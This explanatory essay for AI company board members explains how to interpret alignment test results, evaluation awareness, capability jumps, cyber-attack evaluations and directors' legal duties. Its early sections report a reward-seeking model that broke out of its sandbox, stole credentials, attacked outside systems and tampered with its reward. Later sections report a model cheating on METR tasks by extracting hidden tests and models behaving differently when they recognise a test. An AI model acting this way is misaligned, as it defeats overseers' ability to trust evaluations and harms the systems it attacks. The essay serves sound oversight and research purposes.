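In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later ran a much larger version. They trained a Claude Opus-sized model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. They meant this to be a plausible picture of a normal training run without the usual effort to prevent cheating. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get the answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader appeared to want it. The checkpoint it was trained from never attacked anything without authorization.

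The same model looked well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader and where misconduct would not earn a high reward. The team found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or pursue goals beyond its task. One of the researchers said it was very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong. The team simulated a deliberately bad training process, and calls the link between that process and the real break-ins of 2026 tentative. Still, a model like this might well pass 99.5% of 2,000 alignment tests if few of them included an obvious grader.

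### Models that recognize a test

A test of a model's conduct is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cited evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized alignment tests and often understood their purpose. Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert misbehaviour, though it also cites work on downloadable models that found small effects at most. Companies usually count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, but the UK AI Security Institute found that this count can be misleading. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified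 tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. To look for a better measure, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of techniques for reading a model's internal state, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

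### Line 4: "so we expect the same in deployment"

Ten failures in 2,000 tests is a rate of 0.5%, or about 5,000 failures a day at a million similar interactions a day. Because ten failures is a small sample, the true daily number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 9,200. Even if the model passed all 2,000 tests, there could plausibly be up to 1,500 failures a day.

All of this depends on the word "similar", and alignment tests are rarely similar to ordinary use. They put the model under pressure, while most people want help with an email. The rate in deployment could therefore be far lower than 0.5%. It could also be higher, or consist of worse failures, if users bring situations that the tests left out. Here are three invented versions of deployment, all consistent with the same slide:

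| A million interactions a day | Failures a day |
|---|---|
| All resemble the tests | 5,000 |
| One in 1,000 resembles the tests, and the rest are harmless | 5 |
| As in the row above, but one in 10,000 is of an untested kind in which the model fails 80% of the time | 85 |

The third version has far fewer failures than the first, but 80 of its 85 failures might resemble Mythos 5's attack. A director from the drug industry will know this problem, because patients treated with a drug can differ from those in its trial. Without evidence about how deployment differs from the tests, directors can't use the 99.5% figure to estimate the failure rate after release.

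More tests of the same kind would narrow the range around 0.5% but would not cover situations that nobody has tried. Tests drawn at random from real use, on the other hand, miss rare events. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents, which took place over seven runs. A random sample of 2,000 of those transcripts would have about a one in 34,000 chance of including any of the seven runs.

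A director may infer from line 4 that the model seldom misbehaves in the situations the staff thought to test. To learn more, she can ask, "How will real use differ from these 2,000 tests, and how does the model behave where it differs?"

Staff with a good answer will start by describing what happened in each of the ten failures. The 2,000 tests may be 40 situations in 50 wordings each. If all ten failures came from one situation, the model misbehaves there one time in five. The staff should also say whether they used the failures to retrain the model, since the tests would then no longer be held out. And they should have results from new tests with long tasks, real tools and a score the model can see and try to raise.

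They may reply that they have already tried one set of unusual cases and the model did well. One set may not be enough. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) scored models on several test sets that differed from the training data, and found that doing well on one could go with doing well or badly on another, depending on the model.

Staff can also point out that deployment has protections the tests lacked. Anthropic ran its security exercises without the filters it ships with its products, and it found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. That is a reasonable argument for release, but it depends on the filters, so the committee should see tests of them too. If the staff can't say how real use will differ, the committee can approve a limited release first, monitor it, and compare the failure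 rate in that release with the 0.5% on the slide.

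## Why capabilities can jump

The example briefing ends, "It finished the network-attack exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, against 0 of 10 before; we see no discontinuity." The staff are saying that they see no capability jump, which is a rise in ability much larger than the earlier trend led observers to expect. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real.

### Abilities that small models lack

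*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of abilities it calls emergent, meaning that small models did no better than guessing at a task and much larger ones did far better. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for example, models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion.

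Staff forecast with scaling laws by extending a trend seen in small models. If every small model scores zero on a test of some ability, the trend is flat, and extending it predicts zero for the large model too. By this argument, nobody could have forecast the ability from the small models, and a still larger model may gain abilities, including harmful ones, that today's tests don't reveal.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on a language test called Word in Context, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed, so the flat scores had not shown a limit of the design.

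Wei and colleagues also recognized a weakness in their argument. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so they can hide steady improvement. On six of the tasks, the loss improved as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, and the loss did not predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

### Is the jump only in the scoring?

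A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) developed that weak point into a rival explanation. The paper assumes that a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with its size, as the scaling laws for loss suggest. But many tests give a point only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50% to 90% raises that chance from 3% to 59%. A test with few questions exaggerates the effect, because a model that answers one question in 500 correctly will usually score zero on 100 questions.

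"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When each answer was scored by how many tokens were wrong, performance rose steadily instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the small models did better than guessing. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the examples of emergent abilities. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

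Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring had produced some of the published cases of sudden gains in ability, not that such gains never happen. They noted that they could not test several of the models in question, including PaLM. Staff who cite the paper to show that a model can't surprise anyone are claiming more than it supports.

### What later experiments added

Scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps, because some remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Chinchilla's marks were uneven. Even the probability a model gave to the correct choice, which can rise by any small amount, improved only after the loss had dropped below a certain point.

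Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered a reason for sudden jumps in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models to add long numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times with different random starting values, and then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, most models either could add the longer numbers or couldn't, with few in between. The share that could grew gradually as the models got bigger. Someone who trained just one model at each size might therefore see a smooth climb or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

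The two groups remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of loss. They also appeared when the team reset part of Qwen2.5, a downloadable language model, and trained it further 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies with half a billion parameters learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format and others failed completely, while all the copies with 1.5 billion parameters learned to do so.

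This is awkward for both sides, because the jump remained under a smoother metric but the ability did not appear at a fixed size. This matters to a board because a frontier AI company usually trains its flagship model once, so it gets only one of the possible outcomes.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found something similar within single training runs. Some skills appeared abruptly, at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. Both this study and Zhao and colleagues' study used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than today's flagship models have, so they show that such jumps can happen but not how often they happen at the frontier. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as disputed.

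### Thirty-two steps

The calculation behind the mirage argument matters most for long tasks, such as an attack on a company's network. Suppose the attack has 32 steps, each must succeed, one failure ends the attempt, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of finishing is then the reliability of a single step multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Reliability of each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 | Chance of at least one finish in ten attempts |
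|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 88% |
| 97% | 20 | 38% | 99% |

A forecaster who measured single steps would see reliability go from 90% to 97% and could work out the third column in advance. To her, the leap from 3% to 38% is an artefact of counting only complete attacks. The people who defend the network have good reason to count complete attacks, since what they fear most is an intruder who takes control of everything. They also face attackers who can try again, and the last column shows how quickly repeated attempts turn a modest success rate into near certainty. (An intruder who gets through 20 steps may have stolen plenty already, so defenders shouldn't ignore the second column either.)

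Both descriptions are correct, but they answer different questions. When staff call a jump an artefact, they mean that someone measuring the right thing could have predicted it. That does not show that anyone did measure it, or that the network is any safer.

Real attacks violate the assumption that steps are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues said in a footnote that it was false even for the tokens of an answer. One reason is that a model can recover from mistakes. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time has less than one chance in a thousand of finishing 32 steps. If it learns to notice a failed step and try once more, it gets each step right 96% of the time and finishes all 32 steps 27% of the time, even though each try still has only an 80% chance of success.

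Steps also differ in difficulty. If a task has 31 easy steps and one the model cannot do, its completion rate is zero until it learns that step, and then it is high, even though its average reliability per step has hardly changed. A director can ask where the failed attempts stopped. If they all stopped at the same place, one new skill could sharply raise the completion rate.

### A simulated attack on a company network

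The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test almost exactly like this. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

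On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. That is a solid improvement in steps, but the number of finished attacks went from none to three.

If one failure ended each attempt, averages of 16 and 22 steps would correspond to reliabilities of about 95% and 98% per step, and to completion rates of about 22% and 46%. Both models finished less often than that. This could be chance, since each model made only ten attempts, or a few late steps could be much harder than the others. In a second simulation, which AISI built around industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in a section of ordinary office IT and never reached the industrial part.

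These figures need adjusting in both directions before a committee uses them. AISI's networks had no defenders watching them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target. But AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit, which an attacker with more money could exceed.

A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second simulation in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Both models did much better than AISI's earlier trend on shorter hacking tasks implied, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

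The newer checkpoint matters to a board because the model's name had not changed. A committee that approved Mythos Preview based on the April figures would have approved a noticeably less capable model than the one that existed in May.

### The software around the model

A score can also jump without any change in the model if the harness changes. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes on the model's actions, returns the results, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

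*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, presents a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Members of the public can solve them all. When the benchmark came out in March, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

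With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarized the history when it grew too long. ARC Prize publishes both results because the first compares models under identical conditions, while the second measures a model with the memory features its developer built for it.

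Such settings also mattered for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves as well. After OpenAI's engineers changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra also suggest that such settings matter.

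Comparing scores from different harnesses can make a jump look larger than it was. Many reports of Astra's release compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the second score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise.

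ARC-AGI-3's steep scoring rule probably doesn't explain the rest of the jump. The benchmark squares the ratio of the human baseline to the player's move count, so a player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. But a steep rule matters most when ability improves gradually, and ARC Prize observed something closer to all or nothing. Once a frontier model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Because a single insight can get a model through a whole level, its moves are far from independent, and a smoother score would probably not have given much more warning.

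Harnesses also matter for safety, because a model may already have an ability that a poor harness fails to reveal. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built for a few of the public games. In another game it scored 0.0% both ways, so a better harness doesn't always help. Still, a company that tests a model for dangerous skills with a poor harness can miss a skill that a determined outsider could then elicit.

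### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The result depended on what counted as success, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

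| How METR treated attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

By the first method, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with February's Claude Opus 4.6, and by the third it was more than 20 times ahead. The two results differ so much because the task set contains few very long tasks, and the model had cheated on several of them. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data on some of the tasks that matter most for a high estimate.

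None of the methods is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, but counting it as a success credits the model with days of work it never did. For a committee worried about hacking, though, the cheating is evidence of skill, because attackers also try to get hold of hidden source code.

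METR called none of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and fell short of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI had set beforehand in its Preparedness Framework. METR based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. That is probably sensible but partly circular, because METR is using the trend to decide whether a model has departed from it.

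### Line 5: "we see no discontinuity"

The staff may have a decent basis for the phrase. Perhaps the new model completes 22 steps on average where the old one completed 16, and earlier models had been improving at about that rate. In that case they should show the board the step counts, because the numbers on the slide cannot support the claim.

Suppose the two models are equally able, and 3 of their 20 attempts succeeded. There are 1,140 ways to choose three attempts from 20, and 120 of those use only the new model's ten, so the chance that all three successes would be the new model's is 120/1,140, or about 0.1. (Statisticians call this a one-sided exact test.) Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they call a difference real. So these results do not establish that the new model is better, and they are even weaker evidence of how much better it is. The old model's true completion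 rate could plausibly be anything up to about 31%, and the new one's anything from 7% to 65%.

The result is bad news whether or not anything has changed between the two models, because the company now has a model that can complete the attack and its earlier test gave no warning. If nothing has changed, the best estimate for both models is 3 in 20, or 15%. The old model could then complete the attack too, and the company didn't know. A model with a 15% completion rate has about a one in five chance of failing ten times in a row. If something has changed, the new model is much better at breaking into networks than the last one.

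The statement "We see no discontinuity" is therefore little evidence against a jump, because the test was too small to detect one. Outside evaluators' judgments can have similarly wide margins of error. METR called an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on-trend when its time horizon was somewhere between 75 and 350 minutes. At the fastest rate of progress METR has estimated, that range covers more than six months of improvement.

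More attempts would help with the statistics. With 20 attempts per model and the same proportions (6 successes against 0), the figure from the exact test falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But a committee doesn't need to settle whether there was a jump before it acts. It can ask, "What completion rate did you expect before you ran this, and what rate would have made you tighten security?"

If the staff wrote down a forecast and a threshold in advance, nobody has to argue about the word "discontinuity", because the number of completions determines what the company does. The staff might say that they had forecast one to four completions from the average number of steps, that their threshold was one completion, and that they had already restricted access to the model. If they had neither a forecast nor a threshold, "no discontinuity" is an opinion they formed after seeing the result.

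A threshold is easy to get wrong. If it is two completions in ten attempts, a model with a true completion rate of 15% will fall below it more than half the time, compared with about 20% of the time if the threshold is one. The staff also have to settle the harness, the token budget and the treatment of cheating beforehand, since METR's three figures show what happens when that choice is left open. They can add an earlier warning based on steps completed, such as an average of 16 out of 32, which would go off while complete attacks were still rare.

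Testing several checkpoints during training makes it less likely that a large change will go unnoticed until the end. AISI saw one model's completions rise from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 between two versions, and tests on versions in between might have shown whether the rise was steady. A skill may still appear between two checkpoints, so this testing cannot rule out a jump, but it limits how long the company can have a model with a new skill without knowing it.

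A director without research experience can learn to ask all of this, including whether both models ran in the same harness with the same budget. She will find it much harder to judge whether the harness was any good. OpenAI's own engineers were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score until they read its attempts move by move. The committee needs somebody who has built such tests to judge the harness, preferably from outside the team whose model is up for release.

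## Legal minimums and proposals for director literacy

A committee can hire somebody to judge a test harness, but its other members still have to vote on the result. Courts have had to decide how much directors in other industries must understand about what they vote on. The cases involved a reinsurance broker, a bank and a property group, and in each the judge had to distinguish what every director should know from what a director could leave to specialists.

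### What judges have expected directors to know

The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981). Lillian Pritchard sat on the board of Pritchard & Baird, a broker that her family controlled. The firm passed premiums and claim payments between insurance companies and the insurers that covered part of their risk, so it held millions of dollars a year that belonged to its clients. Her sons, Charles Jr. and William, ran the firm and took this money, which was recorded in the accounts as "shareholders' loans".

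Mrs. Pritchard visited the office once and never read the accounts. They ran to three or four sheets of paper, and included these figures:

| Year | Shareholders' loans | Net brokerage income |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $509,941 | $807,229 |
| 1973 | $3,700,542 | $1,736,349 |
| 1975 | $10,298,039 | $551,598 |

In five years the loans grew from less than two-thirds of the firm's annual brokerage income to almost 19 times that income. The court thought a cursory reading of the accounts would have revealed the problem. It held that a director should acquire at least a rudimentary understanding of the company's business, and that one who lacks this knowledge must get it or refuse to act. Directors may normally rely on the company's accounts, but that did not help Mrs. Pritchard, because these accounts showed the problem. She died before the trial. The trial court entered a judgment of about $10.4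 million against her estate, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding that her negligence helped cause the losses.

Ignorance alone would not have made Mrs. Pritchard liable. The plaintiffs also had to show that an attentive director would have prevented the loss. This was easy to show because the trial judge thought her sons could hardly have resisted a moderately firm objection. The opinion contrasts this with a 1924 case about a company that failed through bad management, in which Judge Learned Hand asked how anyone could know that a single director would have saved it. The court also stressed that the broker held its clients' money in trust, which put Mrs. Pritchard in much the same position as a bank director. Some scholars dislike the decision, including Kesten and Kraakman (2025), who treat it in *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank* as a good story that makes bad law.

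A director who missed the weakness in line 2 of the example briefing would be closer to the 1924 case. To win damages from her, a plaintiff would have to show that asking one more question about reward hacking would have changed what the model later did.

Directors can also lose their careers for failing to understand a business. Barings, then Britain's oldest investment bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost about £827 million. The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a case study of the litigation, explains that his "switching" business was supposed to profit from price differences between derivatives markets. It appeared to earn a large part of the group's profits, yet it kept asking London for cash, £300 million in all. Nobody in London investigated the requests or objectively assessed how he was earning so much. Leeson controlled both the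 front office, which makes the trades, and the back office, which records and settles them.

In *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, decided in late 1998 and reported in 1999, Mr Justice Jonathan Parker found three of the bank's directors unfit to manage a company because they had failed to understand the switching business or keep informed about it. He disqualified Andrew Tuckey, the deputy group chairman, for four years, Anthony Gamby for five and Ronald Baker, Leeson's product manager, for six. CMS's *Delegation or abdication* gives the range for such orders as two to 15 years. He said that directors have a continuing duty to acquire and maintain enough knowledge of the company's business to do their job. They may delegate work and trust the people who do it to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise them.

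How much a director must know depends on her role. The three men held senior positions at a bank, and a court would expect less of a modestly paid outside director at a small company. But according to the case summary *In Re Barings Plc*, the judge also held that a director who was grossly incompetent in his role can't defend himself by arguing that he would have been competent in another, an excuse that might tempt an accomplished outsider.

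Leeson's double role has a milder equivalent at an AI company, where the team that trains a model may also count how often the model cheats. A director can ask who does the counting without knowing any machine learning.

The third case, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), is the most useful because the directors were honest and capable. Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia called the directors of the Centro property group intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but still found that they had broken the law. In September 2007 they had approved annual accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of one Centro group's short-term debt and about A$500 million of another's as long-term. The first group's accounts also omitted about US$1.75 billion in guarantees that it had given after the end of the financial year.

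The directors had relied on people they had no reason to distrust. The judge accepted that they could delegate the preparation of the accounts and could not be expected to master every accounting standard. But they knew or should have known about the debts and guarantees, and the accounting concept they needed was simple. A current liability is broadly one that the company must pay within 12 months. A director who knew these facts and this concept, and who read the accounts carefully, would have questioned them. Australian law also requires the board itself to approve the accounts, so the directors could not delegate that approval to anyone else.

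### Where the line falls between basic and specialist knowledge

Middleton compared Centro with a New Zealand case about the company Feltex, which had also put debt in the wrong category. Companies had been able to call a debt long-term if they reasonably expected that the lender would not demand repayment within a year, but the accounting rules had just changed to require an unconditional right to put off repayment for at least a year. Feltex's directors had hired a large accounting firm to guide the change, and the company's specialist advisers seem to have kept applying the old test. The regulator argued that the directors should have studied the new standards themselves. Judge Doogue called that utterly unrealistic and found that the directors had taken appropriate steps.

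English judges have drawn a similar line. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the judge in *Re Continental Assurance* expected directors to know basic accounting principles but not specialised ones, even though the board included non-practising accountants and a former finance director. But knowing nothing at all does not excuse a director. In the Weavering litigation, according to an account on Mondaq, a director followed his colleague's instructions without question and did not realise until very late who was on the other side of the fund's trades. The judge believed him but still held him liable in negligence.

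Nobody has tested Middleton's reasoning on a machine-learning briefing, but it suggests how a judge might assess one. Line 4 of the briefing reports that the model passed 99.5% of 2,000 alignment tests. Suppose the director knows from the sales plan that customers will leave the model running overnight, and an appendix to the briefing describes the tests as ten-minute exercises. She also needs to understand that a test result covers only cases like those tested, which is about as hard to grasp as the 12-month rule. Like the Centro directors, she has the facts and the concept, so a judge might well expect her to ask about overnight use.

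Line 2 is more like Feltex. To doubt the fall in reward hacking, she would have to find out that the team had trained the model against the detector that produced both figures, and know why that matters. Neither is on the slide. A court would probably let her rely on the staff for that, but the committee still needs somebody who can spot the problem, so the legal minimum is lower than what good oversight requires.

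### What Delaware lets a director leave to others

Delaware law governs Anthropic's board, and it explicitly allows directors to rely on other people. Under subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a director is "fully protected" when she relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. She is also protected when she relies in good faith on outside advisers, if the company chose them with reasonable care and she reasonably believes the matter is within their expertise.

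Read literally, the conditions about care and expertise seem to apply only to the outsiders, but lawyers tend to read them more broadly. *Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and Regner) treats them as covering staff as well, and *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2020) describes the statute as protecting directors who rely reasonably as well as in good faith. A careful director would assume that all the conditions apply to everyone who briefs her, which gives her a reason to find out whether the person presenting a cyber result has ever worked in cyber security.

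The subsection protects a director from having to pay damages, but the advice may still be wrong. If the head of alignment assures the board that 99.5% in testing means 99.5% in use, a director who believes him in good faith may have a complete defence even if the model misbehaves far more often than predicted.

The protection for good-faith reliance may also slightly reward ignorance. A director who knows that a figure is unreliable will find it hard to claim that she relied on it in good faith, while a colleague who didn't notice the problem can easily make that claim. A lawyer might reasonably worry that training the board in machine learning would expose its members to more liability, but the concern is minor. The New Jersey court did not excuse a director for failing to read, and no sensible company would want its safety committee to avoid liability through ignorance.

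Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 decision. The state's Supreme Court strengthened it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In early 2015 Blue Bell had an outbreak of listeria, a foodborne bacterium. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, three people died, and the company had to recall all its products, stop production at every plant and lay off more than a third of its workforce.

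A shareholder sued Blue Bell's directors. The court let the claim go ahead because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Sullivan & Cromwell quotes the court as calling food safety "essential and mission critical" to the business. Management did report to the board on operations, but JD Supra explains that management decided whether those reports mentioned food safety. The court thought this discretion would make the board's duty meaningless. Jones Day (2019) stresses that the legal standard has changed little, since the board must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring and reporting. The decision only allowed the lawsuit to continue, and claims of this kind rarely get that far.

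For a frontier AI company, the obvious equivalent of food safety is control over what its models can do and will do, but a Delaware court might not treat it the same way. The *Marchand* court described food safety as a compliance issue, meaning the company had legal rules to follow, whereas much of what an AI safety committee reviews falls under policies the company wrote for itself. If a court did extend the duty, a company with regular risk reports and a safety committee would probably meet it even if no director could understand the reports, because the test in *Marchand* is whether they reach the board.

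### Two levels of knowledge on an audit committee

American rules do address whether directors can understand financial reports. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the rules that followed set two levels of knowledge for a listed company's audit committee, the group of outside directors that oversees its accounts and its auditor.

The New York Stock Exchange requires every audit committee member to be financially literate, or to become so within a reasonable time after joining, and lets the board define financial literacy. Nasdaq requires each member to be able to read and understand a company's basic financial statements, including its balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement.

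The higher level concerns one member of the audit committee, the "financial expert". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one such expert and, if it doesn't, to explain why. The expert must understand internal controls, the work of an audit committee and accounting principles. She must be able to judge how the company has applied accounting principles to estimates and reserves, where managers have the most room to make results look better. She must also have prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated accounts of similar complexity, or actively supervised people who did. Naming her as the expert does not add to her legal duties or reduce anybody else's.

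A safety committee could copy this almost clause by clause. Every member would have to be able to read a technical briefing, and the company would disclose whether at least one outside member had trained models or run experiments on them. OpenAI could name Zico Kolter. If the two members Reuters named are the only ones on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Anthropic would have to disclose that the committee has no such expert and explain why. It might answer that the committee can call on outside evaluators, or that the company's founders are researchers. Investors could then decide whether the explanation was convincing.

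The clause about supervision would need some thought. Under the SEC's definition, a chief executive can qualify by having overseen a finance department without doing the accounts. An equivalent definition for machine learning would admit a chief executive who has overseen a research laboratory without running an experiment. She would know a good deal about managing researchers, but she may never have been sure of a result and then found a bug in it, and that experience is much of the reason a committee would want an expert.

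### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Machine learning lacks the settled standards that accounting has. A director who learns the definition of "current liability" can apply it to every balance sheet prepared under the same rules. "Reward hacking rate" has no standard definition, so two teams can use different denominators without breaking any rule. A rulebook also could not settle which of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol a board should see.

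The Feltex case shows that accounting standards change and that specialists can miss the change. But the rule Feltex's advisers failed to apply was written down, so anyone could look it up afterwards and establish that the accounts were wrong. No written rule settles a disagreement between two evaluators about whether a model's result with a better harness is its real score.

An audit committee also gets help from an outside accounting firm, which examines a listed company's accounts every year under professional standards and signs an opinion on them. A partner who does this badly can lose the right to practise. A safety committee mostly lacks such help. The White House Accord's outside assessors have no common method, and evaluating AI models is not a licensed profession.

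Accounting knowledge also stays useful longer than knowledge of machine learning benchmarks. Someone who learned to read a balance sheet in 1995 can still read one. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after companies adopted it, so a director who had learned what counts as a good score would have had to start again with another benchmark.

The comparison still helps with the structure. Financial statements also contain estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills, and the two-level rule handles them sensibly by expecting everyone to read the statements and one person to know how managers distort the estimates. Specifying what everyone on a safety committee should be able to read is harder, because there is no agreed equivalent of the balance sheet.

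### What directors' advisers tell them to learn

People who advise boards have been trying for several years to define what directors should know about AI, mostly for companies that don't develop frontier AI. They agree that every director should know something about it, but are vaguer about what.

Gesser and colleagues, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, conclude that all directors should have at least "baseline AI literacy" but don't define the term. They suggest directors build their knowledge through management briefings, outside advisers and regular reports on how the company uses AI.

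Box (2024), in *How to Build the Board's AI Competency*, is more specific. She lists six competencies that a board needs:

- a basic understanding of AI, including machine learning, computer vision and algorithms
- the ability to assess where AI is critical to the business
- business judgment about AI strategy, investment and risk
- a framework for governing AI
- an understanding of ethical practice
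- a commitment to keep learning

Only the first is technical. Box, herself a director, adds that a board needs access to an expert, either as a member or an adviser.

The most detailed technical content comes from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body for American board members. Its *AI and Board Governance* (2023) explains in about a page what a model is, how it learns from data and what a neural network is. It then describes six risks: bias, lack of explainability, privacy, security, misuse and "model drift". It says directors do not need a deep understanding of how AI works.

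That is a fair introduction for the board of a supermarket chain, but it would mislead a director of a frontier AI company on at least two points. The guide's definition of a model includes the ability to perform tasks on unseen data, which assumes what line 4 leaves in doubt. The guide also describes drift as models continuing to change as people use them. A large language model's parameters normally stay fixed while customers use it, and change when the company trains a new checkpoint. A director who thinks that change just happens may not ask who decided to make it or whether anyone tested the result.

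NACD's later guidance, *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), is stricter about which directors need to understand AI. It recommends that every director maintain at least a foundational knowledge of AI, and warns boards against relying on one director or committee for it. It also recommends adding AI to the skills matrix, the board's record of each member's expertise, and having the nominating committee verify directors' claimed AI credentials. Finally, it warns against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. This warning is especially relevant to a frontier AI company, where the staff who want to release a model usually choose which tests are shown to the board.

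Other parts of the guidance don't carry over to companies that build frontier models. One of its warning signs is management describing its AI projects in technical terms without a clear business outcome. At a frontier company, a briefing that gives the business outcome but leaves out how the team measured the risk is more worrying.

### Does the board need a specialist?

Most of these advisers think a board can do without an AI specialist. Corporate Board Member's *5 Reasons Your Board Doesn't Need an 'AI Person'* argues that directors need enough literacy to evaluate the company's AI strategy, but not a PhD in machine learning. It also argues that specialists are often too narrow to connect the technology to the business, and that a board should hold the chief executive responsible for AI rather than pass the subject to one expert.

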